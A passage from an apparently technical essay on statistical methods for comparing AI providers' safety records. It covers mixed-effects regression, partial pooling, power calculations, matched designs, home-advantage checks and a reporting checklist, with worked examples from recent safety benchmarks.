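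These methods would not change the ten-point gap between Alder's and Birch's averages. A mixed-effects model with terms only for questions and AI models would put Alder's average ahead. The set of plausible winners would contain all four large models, three from Alder and one from Birch. This correctly shows that the best models are tied, but a reader could still compare how many models each developer has in the set. Evaluation Cards would add release dates, and parameter counts where these are public. A careful reader could then see that Alder's models are mostly large and recent, but would still have to adjust for size and release date themselves.

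## What controls would make a comparison credible?

The direct way to compare Alder's and Birch's safety practice would be to build each model twice, once with each provider's safety work. Outsiders cannot do this, so they compare the models that providers have released. *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (König, Pawelczyk and colleagues, 2026) treats such comparisons as observational studies. In one of its examples, newer models need much less computing power to reach a given benchmark score. Better architectures could explain this, but so could changes in training data, which developers moved closer to the benchmark tasks over the same years.

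To draw a causal conclusion from released models, an analyst must assume exchangeability, meaning that the groups would have had the same average results under the same treatment. No analysis of the scores can confirm this assumption. König and colleagues add that researchers have largely ignored the problem and seldom use the existing methods for addressing it. An analyst can make the assumption more plausible by stating the estimand, fixing the rule for including models, checking overlap, matching or standardising, modelling the remaining variation, and testing how far the conclusion depends on each choice.

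### Before the first prompt

The estimand should fit in one sentence. For an official comparing providers' safety practices, it could be the average difference in violation rate between two providers' models of the same size and release year, on single harmful requests in English, with each provider's own filters switched on. Filters are part of a provider's practice, so a test without them would compare only the training.

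The analyst should then write down which models count before seeing any scores. *TukaBench* (2026), a safety test in African languages, states that it includes open-weight and proprietary models from the major providers, several generations of the same families, and the latest stable version of each. xAI withdrew Grok-3 and Grok-4 during the study, which could then report only the results collected by that point. A rule therefore needs to cover models withdrawn partway through, as well as closely related models. In *AI Cartography* (2026), Hardy, Reuel and colleagues analysed more than 4,000 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard and warn that many were retrained, merged or compressed versions of a few base models.

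The analyst checks overlap by counting the eligible models in each size and date group. Suppose Juniper and Willow, two more invented providers, have five eligible models each.

| Group | Juniper | Willow |
|---|---|---|
| Small, 2025 | 1 | 2 |
| Small, 2026 | 1 | 1 |
| Large, 2025 | 0 | 1 |
| Large, 2026 | 3 | 1 |

Willow's large model from 2025 has no counterpart from Juniper. The analyst can leave it out and limit the claim to the other three groups, or keep it and rely on a regression to estimate how a large Juniper model from 2025 would have done. Leaving it out is usually better, because readers can see exactly what the claim covers.

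Within the three remaining groups, the analyst can match models one to one or standardise the averages to a common mix. Matching is easier to explain but discards data. Here it would use three models from each provider, and the analyst would need a rule for choosing among Juniper's three large ones, such as picking the one with the closest release date.

### A regression for single responses

Models in the same group still differ in exact size and date, and prompts differ in how often they draw an unsafe response. A mixed-effects model can account for all of this at once. If $p_{ij}$ is the probability that model $i$, made by provider $k(i)$, gives an unsafe response to prompt $j$, then

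$$\ln\frac{p_{ij}}{1-p_{ij}}=\beta_0+\beta_1\,\text{size}_i+\beta_2\,\text{date}_i+a_{k(i)}+u_i+b_j.$$

- $\beta_0$ is the log-odds of an unsafe response for a typical model of average size and date on a typical prompt.
- $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ are the effects of size (usually its logarithm) and release date.
- $a_{k(i)}$ is the amount by which all of a provider's models lie above or below the level that their sizes and dates predict. In a comparison of safety practice, this is the term of interest.
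- $u_i$ is the remaining difference for an individual model.
- $b_j$ is higher for prompts that draw unsafe responses from most models.

The regression assumes that the last three terms vary randomly around zero, with standard deviations $\tau$ for providers, $\sigma_u$ for models and $\sigma_b$ for prompts. All effects are in log-odds, so a provider term of −0.5 lowers a predicted rate from 20% to about 13%, or from 50% to about 38%.

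Omitting $u_i$ would be the most damaging mistake, because the analysis would then count every response as independent evidence about the provider. NIST's basic version has no term for providers, so an analyst who wants to compare them has to add one.

Prompts can also be related to each other. Llewellyn, Thornton and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks*, grouped prompts by similarity of meaning and found that standard methods overstate the number of independent prompts by a factor of 1.3 to 5.6. On one test, two small models had rates of 31% and 21%. After a correction that gives each group of similar prompts equal weight, the rates were 26% and 24%, so most of the ten-point gap came from near-duplicate prompts. When people grouped the prompts by hand, the rates were 20% and 23%, which reversed the order of the models. The order of two close models can therefore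 depend on how the prompts are grouped.

The regression also assumes that size has the same effect for every provider. Hardy and colleagues let the effect of size vary between benchmarks, architectures, contributors and kinds of training. The square of the average effect was only 1.12 times the combined variance of these effects, so they call a single average misleading. Their data are capability scores, but the problem is general. König and colleagues note that pooling families makes an estimate more precise but can make it less accurate for any one family. Estimating a separate effect for each provider takes more models than most providers have.

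A regression can instead have a separate fixed term for every model, as in *Lumen-bench* (2026), a safety test of models that use software tools. Each term absorbs everything constant about a model, including its provider, size and date, so the regression can compare test conditions but not providers. Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 had no harmful outcomes, so their terms could not be estimated and the analysis had to leave them out. Researchers who drop models with perfect records from a safety comparison should say so prominently.

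### What partial pooling does

A regression with random terms can keep a model with no failures, because it moves extreme estimates towards the average. This is called partial pooling. In a simplified version that uses percentage points, the estimate for a provider with $m$ models is

$$\text{overall average}+w\,(\text{provider's average}-\text{overall average}),\qquad w=\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma_u^2/m}.$$

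Suppose the overall violation rate is 25%, with a standard deviation of 10 points between providers and 15 points between models from the same provider. Three providers each average 5%.

| Models behind the 5% average | Weight $w$ | Pooled estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.31 | 18.8% |
| 5 | 0.69 | 11.2% |
| 20 | 0.90 | 7.0% |

Partial pooling keeps a provider's estimate close to the average when the evidence is a single excellent model, because one model is weak evidence about its provider. This makes the estimates more accurate across providers as a whole, but it understates the lead of a provider that really is exceptional.

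The weight depends on $\tau$, which measures how much providers vary in general, and the analyst has to estimate $\tau$ from the providers in the study. With only a few providers, that estimate would be imprecise even if the analyst knew each provider's true level exactly.

| Number of providers | 95% interval for the true $\tau$, as a multiple of the estimate |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.45 to 32 |
| 4 | 0.57 to 3.7 |
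| 10 | 0.69 to 1.8 |
| 15 | 0.73 to 1.6 |

These intervals assume that provider levels are normally distributed, and they are too narrow because each provider's level is itself uncertain. With two providers, an analyst should estimate one fixed difference instead of pooling. With four or five, the estimate of $\tau$ can easily be zero, as it was in the hospital-robot study. A Bayesian analysis avoids the zero by adding a prior assumption about how much providers are likely to differ, but with so few providers the result depends heavily on that assumption.

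### Planning for two providers with five models each

A tester can work out in advance how large a difference a study could detect. Suppose again that models within a provider have a standard deviation of 15 points, and that two providers have five models each. The standard error of the difference between their averages is

$$\sqrt{\frac{15^2}{5}+\frac{15^2}{5}}\approx 9.5\text{ points}.$$

With ten models in total, the 95% interval extends 2.31 standard errors in each direction, or about ±22 points. One provider would have to lead by more than 22 points before the tester could rule out that that provider just happened to release a better batch of models. Even if the true lead were 22 points, the tester would detect it only about half the time.

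More prompts hardly help. With $m$ models per provider, $n$ prompts per model and a typical violation rate $p$, the standard error is roughly

$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{m}\left(\sigma_u^2+\frac{p(1-p)}{n}\right)}.$$

Only the second term in the brackets shrinks as $n$ grows, and it is already small. For a rate of 20%:

| Models per provider | Prompts per model | Standard error | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
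| 5 | 100 | 9.8 points | ±22.6 |
| 5 | 400 | 9.6 points | ±22.1 |
| 5 | 10,000 | 9.5 points | ±21.9 |
| 10 | 400 | 6.8 points | ±14.2 |
| 20 | 400 | 4.8 points | ±9.7 |

Doubling the number of models narrows the margin of error by eight points, while multiplying the number of prompts by 100 narrows it by less than one. However, few providers have 20 comparable models, and detecting a true difference of ten points four times out of five would take about 36 from each provider.

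Matching is more realistic. If the tester pairs the models by size and date, and rates within pairs have a correlation of 0.8, the standard error of the average difference over five pairs falls to 4.2 points and the margin to about ±12. Without matching, the tester would need about 14 models per provider to get the same margin. If the correlation were zero, matching would make the margin slightly wider, because five differences provide less information about the spread than ten separate rates.

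The unit of analysis can affect whether a difference between groups of models is statistically significant. In *JMedEthicBench*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) built a Japanese test of medical ethics and used AI models from five families to select its questions. They then checked whether models from those families had an advantage. The 15 models from the five families scored 1.1 points higher, on a scale from 1 to 10, than three models from other families. This gap was highly significant when they compared the two groups question by question, over 2,345 questions ($p<0.001$), but not significant when they compared them model by model ($p=0.30$). Liu and colleagues rightly prefer the second test, although with only three models in one group it could have missed a real advantage.

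Tests of AI agents have the same limit. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, studied nine capability benchmarks in which models work through scaffolds. They calculated the reliability of each ranking with the same kind of coefficient as Gringras. However many tasks a benchmark has, the reliability cannot exceed

$$\frac{\sigma_M^2}{\sigma_M^2+\sigma_{MA}^2/n_a},$$

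where $\sigma_M^2$ is the variance between models, $\sigma_{MA}^2$ the variance from some models suiting some scaffolds better, and $n_a$ the number of scaffolds. On one web-browsing benchmark with two scaffolds, infinitely many tasks would raise the reliability from 0.148 to 0.153. The largest gain on any of the nine was about 0.10. The same data ranked particular combinations of model and scaffold with a reliability of at least 0.935, so a buyer who will use one of those combinations can trust the ranking much more than someone who wants to know which model is better in general.

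A very small test may not separate models reliably, even when their scores are far apart. *Policy-Grounded Safety Evaluation of 20 Large Language Models* (2025) gave each model ten safety evaluations. The best and worst averages were 34 points apart, yet no model differed significantly from the others after correction for the number of comparisons. More evaluations would help to separate the models, but they would do much less to test the paper's suggestion that the leading models did well because of their providers' strategies.

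### Four designs and what they identify

A study can avoid many of these problems by comparing models that are alike in most respects.

| Design | What stays the same | What the difference measures |
|---|---|---|
| Successive versions from one provider | provider, and sometimes size | everything the provider changed between versions |
| A smaller and a larger model from each provider | provider, and ideally release date | size, plus anything else providers do differently for large models |
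| A base model and its retrained version | size and starting parameters | the retraining |
| One model under two conditions | the whole model | the condition |

**Successive versions** of the same size, such as the two Qwen models with 27 billion parameters, are useful for tracking a provider's progress. If the size changes too, the comparison can't separate the effect of size from that of the newer version. In Zolfaghari's pair of Llama models, for example, the larger one was a newer version released four months after the smaller. Even a real difference between them could have come from other changes Meta made in those months.

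**Size tiers** need similar care. Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026), in *From Small to Large*, tested a smaller and a larger model from each of six providers on 3,076 medical questions. The questions test knowledge, but the same design would suit a safety test. The larger models scored 8.7 percentage points higher on average ($p=0.020$, 95% interval about 2 to 15 points). The sizes of two of the larger models, from OpenAI and Qwen, are undisclosed. When Nananukul and Kejriwal repeated the comparison with open-weight models of known size from the same two providers, the gap fell to 7.2 points.

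The pairs reportedly hold training methods and data roughly constant, but this is doubtful for Meta's pair, Llama 3.1 8B from July 2024 and Llama 4 Maverick from April 2025. That pair has by far the largest gap in the published scores, at almost 19 points. In the version with the two open-weight models, the models in each of the other five pairs were released within about a month of each other. The average gap for those five pairs is 4.9 points, with a 95% interval that just includes zero. Matching on size and provider but not on date may therefore have nearly doubled the apparent effect of size.

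Pairing a model with a retrained version of it gives a cleaner comparison because the retrained version starts from the original's parameters. In Liu and colleagues' test, Qwen3 8B scored 5.60, and a version that another organisation had retrained for medicine scored 4.50. At 32 billion parameters, the scores were 6.40 and 4.85. Size cannot explain either drop, but both medical models come from one organisation, so the result may reflect that organisation's methods more than medical training in general. The 14 such pairs in the hospital-robot study did not show the same decline in safety.

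**Testing one model under two conditions** controls for everything about the model, known or unknown. In *Lumen-bench*, replacing an ethical prompt with a neutral one multiplied the odds of a violation by about 11 (95% interval 6.5 to 20). The interval is wide despite almost 175,000 observations because the analysis treats the 27 models as the independent units. This design can show whether a difference in settings is large enough to explain a gap between two providers, but it provides no evidence about which provider is safer.

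### Testing the test on models of known safety

All of these designs assume that the score measures safety. Gautam, Schwall and colleagues (2026), in *When No Benchmark Exists*, checked this with models whose relative safety they already knew. They were interested in cases such as a Norwegian public agency choosing a model without a labelled safety test in its language. In their method, one AI model (the auditor) plays the user in a set of scenarios, and an AI judge grades the conversation.

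Researchers compared the ordinary model with a version whose tendency to refuse had been removed, for each of three sizes of Qwen 3.5. The two versions have similar abilities, so a valid test should score the ordinary one better because of its safety alone. The researchers ran each version ten times and calculated the probability that a randomly chosen run of the ordinary model scores higher than a randomly chosen run of the altered one. A test no better than chance would give 0.5. With reasonably capable auditors and judges, the result was between 0.89 and 1.00.

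They also checked that scores depended mainly on the model under test. Partial eta-squared, the share of variation a factor explains once the other factors are accounted for, was 0.52 for the tested model, 0.28 for the auditor and 0.25 for the judge. (These shares have different denominators, so they can add up to more than 1.) Most disagreement between judges was about how strict to be, so it largely cancels out when models are compared. The auditor's effect doesn't cancel out, because a very strong auditor pushed even the safe models to low scores and erased the differences between them.

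Gautam and colleagues also say, too optimistically, that scores settle to within about one point after ten runs. They compared averages of fewer runs with the average of all ten and found a typical gap of 8.3 points for one run and 0.9 for nine. The gap for nine runs could hardly be large, because the ten-run average includes those same nine runs. Both gaps are consistent with a standard deviation of about 11 points between runs, which gives a ten-run average a standard error of about 3.5 points.

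The validation shows that the method can detect a very large difference in one kind of safety, the willingness to refuse. A buyer needs to rank two ordinary models with different strengths, and the validation does not show that the method can do this. Gautam and colleagues acknowledge that local experts still have to judge whether the scenarios suit the intended use.

They then applied the method to Borealis and Gemma 3, two model families that come in the same four sizes, using 36 scenarios and scores from 0 to 100.

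| Parameters | Borealis's lead over Gemma 3 |
|---|---|
| 1 billion | 0.8 points |
| 4 billion | 14.2 points |
| 12 billion | 7.0 points |
| 27 billion | 6.0 points |

Borealis leads at every size, and the lead is clearly larger than the variation between runs except at one billion parameters. An agency choosing between the two 27-billion-parameter models can use the result for that pair directly. A general claim about the two developers' methods would rest on only four pairs, and the 95% interval for the average lead runs from about −2 to 16 points, which includes zero. On the scenarios about language, Borealis had more critical failures than Gemma at three of the four sizes. Even the best Borealis model scored only 43.7, which is still unsafe.

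### Checking for a home advantage

AI models often write the prompts for safety tests, and a model might find prompts by its own relatives easier or harder than others do. Averages alone cannot show this, since a family may be safer in general or may write milder prompts. Liu and colleagues removed both influences by subtracting means. If $y_{ij}$ is the score of model $i$ on question $j$, they calculated

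$$e_{ij}=y_{ij}-\bar y_{i}-\bar y_{j},$$

where $\bar y_i$ is the model's average over all questions and $\bar y_j$ is the question's average over all models. They then compared these values for 300 questions written by a model's own family and 300 written by others. A home advantage would make the difference positive.

| Family | Own questions minus others | $p$-value |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | −1.11 points | below 0.001 |
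| Gemini | −0.05 points | 0.61 |
| Qwen | −0.09 points | 0.20 |

No family had an advantage on its own questions, and Claude models did worse on questions written by Claude. Liu and colleagues conclude that Claude's high ranking is, if anything, an underestimate. But the scale's maximum of 10 could also explain why Claude models did worse. They averaged 8.8, about two points above the typical model. If Claude wrote milder questions, on which most models scored 8.5, an analyst who subtracts means would expect Claude models to score above 10. They would then appear to do badly on these questions even if they answered every one perfectly. Repeating the check on questions with low average scores would help distinguish the two explanations.

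Any leaderboard that publishes scores for each prompt could run this check. The same subtraction works for judges, using the judge's family instead of the author's.

### Undisclosed sizes, over-adjustment and cost

The last step is to repeat the analysis with other defensible choices: a different rule for including models, a different measure of size (total parameters or parameters used per word), different weights, a different judge, and each provider left out in turn. Results near the top of a ranking deserve the most suspicion. In *AI Cartography*, adjusting for size, contributor and kind of training left the overall order much the same (a rank correlation of 0.86), but only one model from the original top 1% remained in the top 1%.

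When a provider keeps its models' sizes secret, an analyst can calculate how large the hidden difference would have to be to explain the result. The Claude and GPT averages in the hospital-robot study were 18 points apart when GPT-3.5 Turbo was excluded. If Nakao and Takemoto's estimate of 10.5 points per standard deviation of size for open-weight models also held for proprietary ones, size could account for the whole gap only if the Claude models were larger by about $18/10.5\approx1.7$ standard deviations. Readers can then judge whether that is plausible. Guessing the sizes and entering them in the regression as facts would hide the uncertainty. Substituting open-weight models, as Nananukul and Kejriwal did, avoids guessing but changes which models the conclusion is about.

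Adjusting for too much is as harmful as adjusting for too little. For an official comparing safety practice, a provider's use of filters and its models' capability are both mediators, so the analyst should not adjust for either. Other factors are harder to classify. On the Open LLM Leaderboard, a model's contributor accounted for about 9% of the variation in scores. Someone studying architectures would want to remove that variation, while someone studying training methods would want to explain it. If a factor's causal role is disputed, the analyst can publish the result with and without the adjustment and say which question each answers.

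Simple tests are limited more by the number of comparable models than by money. Nananukul and Kejriwal paid $60.60 to put all 3,076 multiple-choice questions to 12 models. Tests of agents cost far more. Running the full set of nine benchmarks in *Agent Evaluation Reliability* cost over $47,000, but spreading fewer tasks evenly over the benchmarks would have given similar reliability for about $19,000. Once each model has a few hundred prompts, a tester with a fixed budget should therefore add models, scaffolds or benchmarks before adding more prompts.

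### A reporting checklist

NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments on draft guidance for running such tests. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) describes its three stages as defining objectives and choosing benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results. Gautam and colleagues propose a minimum set of disclosures for comparative scores, which includes the claims that the scores do not support. A comparison of providers or kinds of model needs a few more items:

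- the estimand in one sentence, and any nearby claims that the study does not support
- the rule for including models, with every exclusion, withdrawal and failed request
- each model's exact version, test date, release date, base model and size, or a note that the size is undisclosed
- the prompts, number of responses per prompt, settings, filters, judge and judge's instructions
- the number of models from each provider in each group of size and date
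- the difference before and after adjustment, with a causal reason for each adjustment
- an interval based on the number of models or providers, if the claim is about providers
- the range of results under other reasonable choices
- the score of every model on every prompt, or on as many as the tester can release without spoiling the test
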